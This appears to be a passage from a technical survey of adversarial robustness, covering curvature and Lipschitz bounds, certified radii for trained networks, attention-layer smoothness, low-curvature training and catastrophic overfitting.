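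They also trained 192 networks on images shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. For a random linear function, the mean squared change needed to fool the classifier is inversely proportional to the number of pixels, so it should fall by a factor of 39 over this range. For ordinarily trained networks on two of the three data sets, the change that fooled 90% of images fell by factors between 6.5 and 132. The decrease is consistent with the direction of the linear calculation, but the factors vary too widely for dimension to be the only cause.

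The models built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, support this conclusion. They resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the encoder's input dimension never changes, yet the required mean squared change still fell by factors of 6.5 and 26. The greater detail in larger originals could contribute to this drop, as could the greater freedom they give the attacker before the resizing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the architecture is mainly responsible.

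### Which conditions hold?

Gradients are probably strong at many inputs after ordinary training, but it is doubtful that they stay strong after very long training. The short distances that Paiton and colleagues measured require a steep slope somewhere between the image and the boundary, but not necessarily at the image. The drop in the average gradient late in training shows that the slope at the image can shrink.

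ReLU networks do not have Lipschitz gradients. With smooth activations, the gradient's Lipschitz constant L must be small enough that 2Lf ≤ g², and none of these experiments shows that it is. In ordinary networks, the decision boundary is close in many directions, so the condition is unlikely to hold over the whole ball of perturbations available to an attacker.

Local flatness holds approximately for random directions at the usual attack sizes, at least in the adversarially trained models that Melamed and colleagues tested. It holds less well along the gradient, and how well it holds varies between images. In ordinary networks, it must hold within some small distance of a typical input, because the gradient is well defined there. At the distance of the decision boundary, a gradient that changes little in every direction is hard to reconcile with 50 perpendicular directions that change the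 label.

A weaker form of linearity remains plausible, in which a network can curve strongly along a few dozen of its 3,072 input directions and still be almost linear along most of the others. The scaling of attacks in random subspaces and the ranking of classes by their margins both agree with the linear calculation, and neither requires the gradient to be nearly constant in every direction.

### Are practical networks lazy?

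Evidence on this question has to come from the weights, the active neurons or the kernel, because test accuracy is not enough to answer it. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 with a scale factor that gradually moves training from lazy to rich. Accuracy improved at both ends, although the weights hardly changed at the lazy end.

In a lazy network, the neural tangent kernel stays close to its initial value. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) tracked the kernel of a one-hidden-layer network learning to add numbers modulo 29. At first, a group of 56 leading kernel directions barely overlapped with the waves that the trained network uses to represent the sum. After training, the overlap was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. It grew fastest around the time the network began to generalise. A small transformer showed a similar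 change.

These networks were therefore not lazy, though another group of kernel directions matched useful features from the start. Lin also found that the kernel of a trained language model, Gemma-3-270M, reflects grammatical categories. This is weaker evidence that training changes the kernel, because Lin did not compare it with the kernel before training.

Changes in linear regions also suggest that training leaves the lazy regime. Patel and Montúfar show that lazy training hardly changes region density in shallow networks, whereas the experiments on image classifiers and language models found large changes. Many of these experiments continued training long after test accuracy levelled off, so they do not show how far a network is from the lazy regime when training stops earlier. None of these studies measures how far the weights or the kernel of a large commercial model move from their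 initial values. The available evidence suggests that ordinary training usually leaves the lazy regime, and that how far it departs depends on the scale of the output, the learning rate and the length of training.

A flat gradient would not change this conclusion, because a network can be linear in its input without being lazy, as the earlier example w₁w₂x shows. Flat gradients can explain why a single step fools a trained network. But showing that the random initialization is responsible requires a different experiment, such as removing the initial function and measuring whether the boundary moves away.

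## Using curvature bounds to train and certify networks

Sampling gradients around an input can miss the direction in which the gradient changes most. A bound computed from the network's weights covers every direction, so it turns the distance estimates for Lipschitz gradients into proofs about a particular network. It is hard to find a bound small enough to be useful.

### From weights to a bound on the Hessian

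Suppose the first few layers compute a map u and the next layer applies a map v. Let K_u and K_v be Lipschitz constants of these maps, and L_u and L_v Lipschitz constants of their derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of v(u(x)) is the derivative of v at u(x) times the derivative of u at x. Per unit of distance that x moves, the derivative of u changes by at most L_u, and v amplifies this change by at most K_v. Meanwhile u(x) moves by at most K_u, so the derivative of v changes by at most L_vK_u, and the derivative of u multiplies this by at most K_u again. The combined map therefore satisfies

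L ≤ K_v L_u + L_v K_u².

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* applies this rule from the first layer to the last. For a layer ψ(Wx), K is at most the largest slope of ψ times the norm of W, which is the most that W can stretch a vector. L is at most the product of the largest |ψ''|, the norm of W and the length of W's longest row. For tanh, the largest slope is 1 and the largest |ψ''| is 0.77. The rule does not cover ReLU, but it does cover the activation ELU, which has a Lipschitz slope despite having no second derivative at zero.

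The bound can grow quickly with depth. If every layer has K = 2 and L = 1, the bound is 1 after one layer, 6 after two, 28 after three, 120 after four and 496 after five. With K = 1, it would be only 5 after five layers. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves that the bound grows linearly with depth when every layer has K = 1. In the paper's comparison of random networks with two to five layers, the bounds for unconstrained networks grew much faster.

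Part of this growth comes from the method, not the network. The rule assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. It also assumes that each neuron can have its largest slope and its largest curvature at once. This is impossible for tanh, because the curvature is zero where the slope is 1, and the slope is only 2/3 where the curvature peaks. Contributions of opposite sign also cancel in the real Hessian, but the bound adds their sizes.

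Singla and Feizi had earlier bounded the Hessian of a deep network by a sum with one term per hidden layer, and that bound has the same weaknesses. They found a sharper bound for networks with one hidden layer by letting each ψ''(w_ℓ·x) take its largest or smallest possible value independently of the others and computing the extreme eigenvalues of the resulting matrices.

### A two-layer example

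Consider the network

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.1·tanh(3x₁) + tanh(x₂)

at the origin. There f is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.3, 1), with length 1.04, so the first-order margin is 0.479. The Hessian is diagonal. Its entries are 0.9·ψ''(3x₁) and ψ''(x₂), which never exceed 0.69 and 0.77 in size, so L = 0.77.

The general bound for deep networks is looser. It combines the longest hidden weight vector, of length 3, with the largest output weight, 1, although these belong to different neurons. This gives L = 0.77 · 3² · 1 = 6.9. The table shows the bound on the distance to the boundary that follows from each constant.

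| Constant used | Boundary at least this far away | Boundary at most this far away |
|---|---|---|
| K = 3.0, the product of the layers' norms | 0.166 | no bound |
| L = 6.9 | 0.258 | no bound |
| L = 0.77 | 0.415 | 0.621 |
| K = 1.04, the exact Lipschitz constant | 0.479 | no bound |
| True distance | 0.517 | 0.517 |

*Compositional Curvature Bounds* derives a condition for when the curvature certificate is at least as good as the Lipschitz certificate f/K. In the notation used here, it is

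L ≤ 2K(K − g)/f.

The example network is steepest at the origin, so g equals the exact K, the right side is zero, and the exact Lipschitz constant gives the better certificate. But the exact K is infeasible to compute for a large network. With the computable value of 3.0, the right side is about 24, and the curvature bound easily gives the better certificate. Curvature bounds are therefore most useful at inputs where the slope is much gentler than the smallest K one can prove.

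The same calculation works for a random tanh network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden neurons, scaled as in the theorems of Bubeck and colleagues. The hidden weight matrix has a norm of about 2, so L is at most 0.77 · 2²/√784 = 0.11. At a typical input, f is about 0.63 and g about 0.68, so 2Lf/g² is about 0.3. The distance to the boundary is then between 0.93 and 1.09 times the first-order margin. The asymptotic theorems are too loose to prove bounds this precise for a network of this size.

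### Certificates for trained networks

Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks on MNIST with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer and added a small multiple of the curvature bound to the training loss. The table gives the average distance they could certify with and without this penalty. For comparison, it includes CROWN, an earlier method that encloses each activation between two straight lines and does not use curvature.

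| Layers | Curvature penalty | Test accuracy | Average certificate, CROWN | Average certificate, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.4% | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | Yes | 98.1% | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | No | 98.4% | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | No | 98.4% | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Yes | 97.4% | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the curvature certificate is nearly zero for four-layer networks. The penalty makes it about 230 times larger, but only doubles the CROWN certificate for the same networks. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from a tighter curvature bound and a smaller part from the decision boundary moving farther from the inputs. Singla and Feizi also found that the penalty brought the curvature bound much closer to the largest Hessian eigenvalues they measured at test images.

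Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave certified accuracies of 70%, 58% and 53% at a radius of 1.58 for softplus networks of two, three and four layers. Methods based on interval bounds reached 45% at most. However, Singla and Feizi certify only against the class with the second-highest score unless they state otherwise. A radius guaranteed against every other class would be the smallest of nine such distances, so their figures may be too high.

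Their bound was impractical for convolutional layers because it would require writing each one as a huge full matrix. The compositional rule doesn't require this, and *Compositional Curvature Bounds* tests the rule on CIFAR-10. Here 36/255 is a Euclidean length of 0.14, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
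|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Lipschitz-based | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected | Lipschitz-based | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| Layers with K = 1 | No penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Layers with K = 1 | Curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

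The networks trained with a curvature penalty also used a modified cross-entropy loss, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Ordinary training of the convolutional network gave 80% accuracy, but no certified accuracy at any of these radii.

The same bound can prove that a network is vulnerable. For one fully connected network with 56.2% accuracy, the curvature bound certified 47.2% of the test images at 36/255. For 808 images, the Lipschitz-gradient condition 2Lf ≤ g² held for at least one rival class, which proves that an adversarial example exists within a known distance. This distance was at most 36/255 for 645 of them, so the true robust accuracy at this radius lies between 47.2% and 49.7%. The condition can therefore hold in a trained network, although this one was explicitly trained to have small curvature.

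### Bounding how fast the Hessian changes

L describes the worst curvature anywhere, while the curvature at a given input may be far smaller. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute the actual Hessian at the input and combine it with a bound M on how fast the Hessian changes per unit of distance. Applied to the distance from the boundary, their result implies that no perturbation of length ε or less changes the class if

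f − gε − λε²/2 − Mε³/6 > 0,

where λ is the size of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue at the input, or zero if it has none. This improves on the bound with L when ε is at most 3(L − λ)/M.

In the two-layer example, the Hessian at the origin is zero and M = 5.4. The certificate rises only from 0.415 to 0.417, because at that distance the cubic error term is almost as large as the quadratic term it replaces. The cubic term is four times smaller than the quadratic term for a step of 0.1, and 43 times smaller for a step of 0.01.

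The method therefore suits verifiers that work on small regions. Entesari and Fazlyab use branch and bound, which divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes until the bounds on each are tight enough. They tested it on a network that controls a simulated quadrotor. The network has six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons and three outputs. The task was to enclose all the states the quadrotor could reach within one second.

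With a tolerance of 0.01, the new bounds needed about 120,000 boxes and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 boxes and 320 seconds for first-order bounds. With a tolerance of 0.001, they needed 435,000 boxes instead of 1.6 million, but the running time hardly changed (531 seconds instead of 555), because each box took longer to process.

These experiments give no certified radii for image classifiers, and the approach would be hard to extend to them. Halving every side of a box produces 64 smaller boxes in six dimensions and 2^3072 in the input space of CIFAR-10. The bound M also grows faster with depth than L does, since it contains cubes of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constants. Wei and colleagues show that M grows quadratically with depth even when every layer has K = 1.

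### Attention layers

The compositional rule requires a Lipschitz constant for every layer, and the standard attention layer of a transformer has none. This layer applies a linear map to the tokens, which are vectors representing pieces of the input, and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that its slope is unbounded by looking at a token equal to zero. All its dot products are zero, so it gives every token the same weight. Take three one-dimensional tokens 0, s and −s, with weights proportional to exp(x_i x_j). The first output is their average, zero. Its derivative with respect to the first token is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or

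2s²/3 + 1/3.

This is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. If the other tokens are far apart, a slight change in the first token is enough to shift nearly all the weight to one of them.

The example also rules out a global L, because its gradient grows with the square of the distance from the origin and a Lipschitz gradient can grow at most linearly.

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, which makes the layer Lipschitz if the two linear maps that produce the scores are the same. Their bound on its Lipschitz constant grows slightly faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. The alternative is to keep standard attention and limit the size of its inputs, which normalisation layers already do in most transformers. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that for n token vectors of bounded length, the Lipschitz constant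 of standard attention is at most a constant times √n.

Castin and colleagues found that, on real text, the local slope of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2 grew only like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would thus multiply the slope by about 3, compared with 10 under the worst-case growth of √n. They also constructed inputs for which the slope did grow like √n, so an attacker may be able to find inputs where it is much steeper than on ordinary text.

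Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, compare this result with two others. One, from 2024, is looser and grows like n². The other, from 2025, depends on the attention weights at a particular input, and its main term vanishes if each token's attention is entirely on a single token. Such a bound can be much smaller, but a certificate needs its largest value over all permitted perturbations, not just its value at the input.

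Normalisation solves only part of the problem. Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation amplifies changes, and that this amplification grows without limit as the variance within a token approaches zero. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for small curvature

Penalising a bound on L restricts the network everywhere, including places far from any data. Several methods instead estimate how non-linear the training loss ℓ is around each training input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise

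|∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)|²,

where h is a fixed step size and z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient. They found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved, and that their penalty alone produces robustness on par with it.

Qin and colleagues (2019) penalise the largest error of the linear prediction,

E(x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| over all permitted δ,

together with the size of δ·∇ℓ(x) at the δ where this error is largest. They reported 47% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that change each pixel by up to 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) compare the gradient at x with the gradient at a random permitted perturbation, and penalise one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This controls the gradient's direction but not its length.

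Srinivas and colleagues (2022) limit curvature through the architecture, using a modified softplus activation and a batch normalisation with a bounded Lipschitz constant. They measure curvature as L/g, the Hessian's norm L divided by the gradient's norm g. Multiplying all the scores by a small positive number shrinks L without changing the predicted classes, but it does not shrink L/g.

The activation function can also affect how well a network keeps its robustness during training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, which common regularisation techniques had failed to do.

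Low curvature near the training data does not imply a small global bound on curvature. In Singla and Feizi's experiments, sigmoid networks trained against PGD still had high curvature. Singla and Feizi looked for the largest Hessian eigenvalues across test images and examined a bound for the whole input space, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the loss around data points.

The 2026 work on curvature by Entesari and Fazlyab and by Wei and colleagues concerns proofs for small control networks. For image classifiers, Brau and colleagues recommend networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which give a certificate after a single evaluation. They still list adversarial training as a method without guarantees, because its robustness can only be measured against known attacks. The same limitation applies to penalties that only estimate curvature.

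### Why flatter networks can be more robust

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, yet all these methods make networks more linear to protect them. The two claims are compatible because, as the distance bounds show, flatness makes the first-order margin accurate but does not make it large. Brau and colleagues give the extreme case of a linear classifier whose inputs all lie close to the boundary. Its certificates are exact, and they show that small perturbations can change its predictions.

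The objective of Qin and colleagues shows what else training has to do. For every permitted δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + E(x).

A small E(x) keeps the loss from rising much more between x and x + δ than its linear approximation at x does. The other two terms are small only if the network fits the input well and has a gentle slope in the direction of the attack. Together, these two conditions amount to a large first-order margin.

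The ratio that determines the accuracy of the margin connects the two goals:

2Lf/g² = 2 · (L/g) · (f/g).

Suppose f/g is 0.1 and this ratio is 8, so the curvature certificate is 0.05. Removing all curvature doubles the certificate to 0.1. Any further increase has to come from f/g. If training raises f/g to 0.5 while L/g stays the same, the ratio rises to 40, but the certificate rises only to 0.135. A robust network therefore needs to be flat over a longer distance than a fragile one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with K = 1 layers, adding the curvature penalty raised certified accuracy by 5 percentage points at the largest radius but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 points.

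### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

A defence masks gradients if attacks fail because the gradient is misleading, rather than because the boundary is far away. Saturated outputs and rapidly fluctuating gradients both have this effect. Singla and Feizi cite work by Athalye and colleagues (2018), who broke most of the empirical defences presented at one major conference that year by designing a separate attack for each.

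One-step adversarial training can itself create the problem, because it lowers the loss only at the point where a single gradient step of fixed size ends. Training can make that point safe either by moving the decision boundary beyond the reach of the attack or by bending the function so that the step overshoots a region of misclassified inputs.

For an attack of length ε, let t be the fraction of the full step taken, and suppose that along the step

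f = 1 − 6t(1 − t).

At t = 0, f is 1 and falls steeply, so the gradient gives the right direction for an attack. At t = 1, f is 1 again, so the one-step attack fails. Halfway, however, f is −0.5. An attack with steps a quarter as long crosses the boundary on its first step, where f is −0.125.

The boundary is only 0.21ε away, even though the classifier passes a one-step test at ε. Measured along this line, L is 12/ε² and g is 6/ε, so the Lipschitz-gradient bounds place the boundary between 0.15ε and 0.21ε. The condition 2Lf ≤ g² holds, but it guarantees a successful attack only for a step of the right length. Local flatness fails completely over the full length of the attack, because the gradient reverses direction.

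In practice the change can be sudden, hence the name catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against the one-step attack keeps rising while accuracy against PGD drops towards zero, even on the training images. Robust overfitting, by contrast, also affects training with multi-step attacks and mainly reduces robustness on new images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty targets catastrophic overfitting. In the example, the gradients at the two ends of the step point in opposite directions, so their penalty would take its largest possible value.

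Multi-step attacks from several random starting points detect this failure, but a different form of masking might still defeat them. A proven bound on L does not have this weakness. If f is 1 and the gradient at the input is almost zero, a boundary at distance r requires L to be at least about 2/r². So when the gradient is small but a boundary is nearby, L must be large, which makes the certified radius small.
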